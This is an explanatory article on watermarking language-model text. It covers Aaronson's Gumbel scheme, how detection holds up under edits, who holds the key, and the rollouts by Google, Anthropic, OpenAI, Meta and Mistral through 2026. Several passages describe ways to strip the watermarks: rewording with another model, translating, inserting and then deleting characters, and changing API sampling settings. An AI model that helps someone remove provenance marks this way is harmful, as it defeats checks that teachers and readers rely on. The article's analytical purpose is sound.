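The detection score is a sum over n-grams, so a single edit can't destroy it. Moving a paragraph changes only the few n-grams that cross its edges. Even if someone shuffles all of an essay's sentences, a 20-token sentence keeps 16 of its 20 5-grams.

The stronger the watermark is to begin with, the more editing it can survive. In tests by Fu and colleagues with a 1% false-positive rate, the detector missed 1.2% of marked 40-token passages when Llama 2 continued web text, and none at 100 tokens. The chat model's answers were much more predictable, and the detector missed 81% of them at 40 tokens and 57% at 100. Kirchenbauer's method missed 90% of the 100-token answers. Tsur and colleagues improved detection on predictable text by replacing the Gumbel distribution with one that produces extreme values more often, which still leaves the average probabilities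 unchanged.

Aaronson expects most computer code to have plenty of entropy, for example in variable names and spacing, but a reader replied that many projects use automatic formatters, which remove any choice about spacing.

Fu and colleagues also used a second language model, T5, to replace short stretches of the 40-token web passages. This barely changed detection of the Gumbel watermark but made most of the other watermarks they tested much harder to detect. In the experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, by contrast, random edits nearly eliminated detection with 5-grams. Their result is the better guide to catching cheats because they used a chat model and a false-positive limit 1,000 times stricter.

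The fixed-list version is more robust to edits because replacing one token doesn't change the numbers used for its neighbours. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect it in 35 tokens of ordinary model text, at a false-positive rate of 1%, after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. They detected only about a quarter of Alpaca's answers, which were more predictable and had a median length of about 100 tokens. They also point out that changing 20% of the tokens can defeat a scheme based on 5-grams, although about a third of the 5-grams survive if the changes are random.

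Translating the text or rewording it with another model replaces most of the n-grams and can remove the watermark entirely, as Aaronson has said from the start. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that evading a good watermark should take about as much effort as writing the text without the model. By this standard, the Gumbel watermark works against a student who copies and pastes the output, but not against one who can reword it with an unwatermarked model.

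The stricter schemes have the same problem. Christ and colleagues prove that anyone with enough access to a model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Aaronson also cites a result by Boaz Barak and co-authors suggesting that no watermark can be foolproof. It assumes that small edits can turn any good version of a text into any other without making it worse along the way, which two of Aaronson's readers doubted. Aaronson hopes that "semantic" watermarks, which mark the underlying concepts instead of the tokens, will be much harder to remove. He writes that they seem to work but have no theoretical guarantees.

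### Who should hold the key?

If the key is secret, outsiders have to trust the company's answer. A student whose text the detector flags can't recompute the score, and a teacher can't check a text unless the company allows it.

If the company publishes the key, anyone can check a text for the watermark. Christ and colleagues note that publishing the key doesn't reduce the quality of the writing, although the watermark is then no longer undetectable. But anyone with the key can also write text that gets a high score, making it look as if someone else had used AI, or test whether an edited text still has the watermark. The company can prevent some of this by keeping the key secret and offering detection as an online service. Outsiders then can't compute a text's score themselves, but they can still resubmit the text after each edit.

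False positives also add up when there are many keys. As a reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out, checking whether any AI wrote a text means testing it for every company's watermark. With 100 keys and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for each, about one human-written text in 1,000 would be flagged by at least one test.

In 2023, Aaronson asked whether a watermark could work like public-key cryptography, with a private key for inserting the mark and a public key for detecting it. Cryptographers have since proposed such schemes. One, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023), hides a digital signature in the text that anyone can verify but only the company can produce. Christ and colleagues listed provably unforgeable watermarks as an open problem in their slides, and *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proposes one meant to be both unforgeable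 and robust.

So the answer to his question is yes in principle. But a signature is hundreds of bits long, and recovering it from an edited text is harder than adding up a score. Public-key cryptography also can't stop cheats from testing their edits, because anyone can run the detector.

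## Why did OpenAI hold it back, and how did text watermarks come into use anyway?

OpenAI said publicly that it held back its watermark mainly because people could easily remove it and because it might harm some groups of users. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders worried mostly about losing customers. Google added a similar watermark to its Gemini chatbots in 2024, and a European law led Anthropic and then OpenAI to follow in 2026.

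### Why OpenAI hesitated

The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public in August 2024, citing internal documents and unnamed sources. According to The Verge's summary of the story, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the watermark and a detector had been ready for about a year, but OpenAI's staff disagreed about releasing them.

According to the documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective once ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much text was enough or how often the detector flagged human writing. It could be the share of marked texts that the detector caught, or the confidence attached to a match. These are different measures, because a detector can be highly reliable when it reports a match and still miss many marked texts. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson used a similar figure in the second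 sense, saying that someone with the key could be more than 99.9% confident that a document came from ChatGPT.

The documents also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. These results are compatible because a detector mostly benefits readers and teachers, and some ChatGPT users want to hide their use of it from them. People who say they will use a product less don't always do so, but OpenAI couldn't check what users would actually do because no major chatbot had a text watermark in 2023.

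OpenAI responded to the article by updating an earlier blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. It confirmed that it had built a text watermark and called it highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But it said anyone could defeat the watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. This last method breaks up every n-gram.

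OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. If someone wrote an essay and had ChatGPT polish it, the detector could flag it, and a teacher might treat that as cheating. A classifier might also flag English they wrote without AI, but a watermark detector wouldn't.

OpenAI's statement did not mention losing customers, but Aaronson has given that as the main reason, and the second survey supports him. He is not neutral, since he invented the scheme and wanted OpenAI to use it. But he had said from the start that rewording could remove the watermark, and OpenAI still built a detector, so that weakness alone doesn't explain the decision.

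### Why no company wanted to go first

A company that watermarks its text when its rivals don't gives some of its users a reason to switch. It also gets only part of the benefit, because people who want to cheat can use a rival's model. If every company watermarked its text, none would lose customers to the others over it, so each might be happy with a common rule but still refuse to act alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

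Aaronson hoped that California would require watermarks. The state's AI Transparency Act of 2024 does require large AI providers to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but it exempts text, "for some reason", as Aaronson put it. Companies could therefore keep selling chatbots in California without watermarking their text.

Even under a law that covers text, anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, because they control the software that samples the tokens.

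### Google's tournament

Google began watermarking text without a law requiring it. It added SynthID-Text to Gemini in 2024, and its researchers believed this was the first large-scale use of a watermark for generated text, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

Aaronson's rule compares all the candidate tokens at once. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how SynthID-Text instead runs a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates from the next-token distribution and gives each a pseudorandom number based on the key and the preceding tokens. Candidates with higher numbers advance, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token.

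The simplest tournament has one match between two candidates, with numbers that are either 0 or 1 and a coin flip to settle ties. The software may draw the same word twice. Suppose the model again gives "pasta" a probability of 50%, "fish" 30% and "soup" 20%.

- If "fish" has a 1 and the other words have a 0, "fish" wins whenever the software draws it at least once, which happens 51% of the time.
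- If "fish" has a 0 and the other words have a 1, "fish" wins only if the software draws it twice, which happens 9% of the time.

The average of 51% and 9% is 30%, the probability the model gave "fish". Every other assignment of numbers also has an opposite that balances it, so this version of SynthID-Text is distortion-free for a single token, like the Gumbel watermark.

The detector recomputes the numbers and averages them over the text. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In the dinner example, the two draws are different words 62% of the time. In those cases the winner's number averages 0.75, which raises the overall average to 0.655. Like Aaronson's, this detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities.

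The main practical difference is that the key completely determines the choice under Aaronson's rule, while a tournament with one match leaves a lot to chance. Each extra round gives the key more influence, which makes the watermark easier to detect but the answers more alike. SynthID-Text also has a mode that changes the average probabilities in return for a stronger signal.

Google tested the watermark by comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. It found no significant difference. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but ratings could easily miss rare damage, such as an error in a computer program. Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results.

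Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random numbers used for sampling. On code, it reduced correctness by three percentage points for one model and had no measurable effect on the other. The detector did little better than chance on code, so watermarking it had almost no benefit to offset the possible loss of correctness.

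Aaronson wrote that SynthID-Text was "extremely similar" to his proposal, but he complained that people had to apply to Google to use the detector and that the company was "stingy" with access. Gemini's watermark was of little use to his university colleagues, who wanted to know whether their students were cheating.

### What the European law changed

Unlike California's law, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers text. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, this delay applied only to technical marking by providers. Duties to disclose AI-generated content openly, for example by labelling deepfakes, began in August.

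The law doesn't require any particular watermark. The European Commission's AI Office issued a voluntary Code of Practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. About 190 organisations had signed by 2 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI had also helped draft it, along with hundreds of others.

A company that watermarks its text in Europe now has less reason to fear competition from rivals that don't, because they have the same legal duty. Outside Europe, that fear is still a reason not to watermark, and Anthropic and OpenAI responded to it differently.

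### Anthropic marks Claude everywhere

Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reported on 11 August that Anthropic planned to watermark Claude's text. Three days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) said the company would use a version of SynthID-Text and traced this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic would apply the watermark worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to one region.

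Aaronson wrote that month that Anthropic was "now watermarking" Claude's output, although Anthropic's post referred to "future" models. His description has since become accurate. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the new Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier version of the list showed no text watermarks for several older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

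Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Someone who uses these models through Anthropic's API may therefore be able to avoid the watermark without editing the text.

Anthropic also says that the watermark can only show that Claude was probably involved. It can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original. If Claude only lightly proofreads a text, it may choose too few of the words for the watermark to be detected. Short passages, factual text and exact code also give a weak signal.

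Anthropic offers the detector only as a private preview, to eligible regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, among others, and to selected businesses that need to check their own output. Aaronson had expected anyone to be able to use it. Access for educational organisations might still help the colleagues who kept asking him for a detector.

The public reaction partly matched OpenAI's fears. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions in protest. Within a week, a tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Neither the stars nor the press reports show how many customers Anthropic lost, so they aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI's survey had predicted the size of the problem.

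Some users also suspected that the watermark could identify them. Anthropic says it contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could still trace a text by giving each customer a different key and checking which one matched. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that it does this without an audit of how it manages its keys, but there is no evidence that it does.

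### OpenAI returns with textGrain

OpenAI announced its own text watermark on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company presented the decision as a response to the AI Act but still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI would add textGrain to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the coming weeks". API customers anywhere in the world could turn it on for selected models, but it would stay off by default. OpenAI thus avoided most of the competitive risk outside Europe that Anthropic had accepted.

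OpenAI restricted the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false positives. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%.

A large drop is to be expected with a watermark that depends on n-grams. For example, changing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave only about 24% of 5-grams intact. Even on unedited text, a false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for a teacher to treat a match as proof of cheating.

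Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, describe how textGrain chooses a token:

1. The key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with pseudorandom costs. The table has a row for each block and several columns.
2. The software spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting more of it where the cost is low. It limits how far it favours the cheapest places, so that some choice remains.
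3. The key selects a column. The software then uses fresh random numbers to draw a block according to the probabilities in that column, and a token from within the block.

The second step is an optimal-transport problem, a standard calculation for moving quantities between places efficiently. The software tunes it so that the key removes a set fraction of the token's entropy, whereas the key in Aaronson's original scheme removes all of it. If the key removes half the entropy of an even choice between two tokens, half a bit of uncertainty remains, and repeated prompts can still produce different answers.

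Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. Leaving more variety in the answers therefore lowers the maximum detection rate for any such method. This may help explain OpenAI's modest detection rates, if the company chose to leave a lot of variety in ChatGPT's answers.

Like Aaronson's scheme, TextGrain gets its pseudorandom numbers from a key and the preceding tokens, uses the Gumbel distribution, and aims to preserve the model's average probabilities. Sander and colleagues call Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme the earliest of this distortion-free type. But TextGrain's transport step chooses tokens differently, and the similarities don't prove that OpenAI's engineers started from the 2022 prototype.

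In October, Sander and colleagues already counted textGrain among the watermarks in use. OpenAI's business customers could turn it on from the day of the announcement. It remains unconfirmed whether textGrain had reached all eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU by the 2 December deadline.

### Aaronson's rule at Meta and Mistral

Two other companies have built on the Gumbel rule more directly. Meta released *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a version that switches at random between two keys so that the same prompt can get different answers. The detector can't identify which key produced a token, so it has to average the scores from both, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.4. TextSeal2, from October, merges the keys into one and mixes the resulting numbers with fresh noise before applying Aaronson's rule.

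Meta also wanted the watermark to work with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement has to follow a different probability distribution, so reusing the draft's pseudorandom numbers in the ordinary way would distort the text. Meta's solution treats the choice of token as a race over random distances. When one token wins, the others' remaining distances have the same distribution as the original ones, so the software can use them for a second race.

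Sander and colleagues compared the methods on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with similar variety in the answers.

| Method | Detected with ordinary decoding | Detected with speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

TextGrain's own method for speculative decoding raised its detection rate from 67% to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. With ordinary decoding, the differences between SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 are within the margin of error.

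On 2 December, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* introduced another watermark that uses the Gumbel rule itself. For each request, the software picks one of several hidden sets of keys, so this scheme too can give different answers to the same prompt. In Mistral's tests, its detector caught 91–95% of 256-token answers at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, a higher share than for SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. OpenAI had reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, so all three companies have published comparisons in which their own watermark performs best or ties for best.
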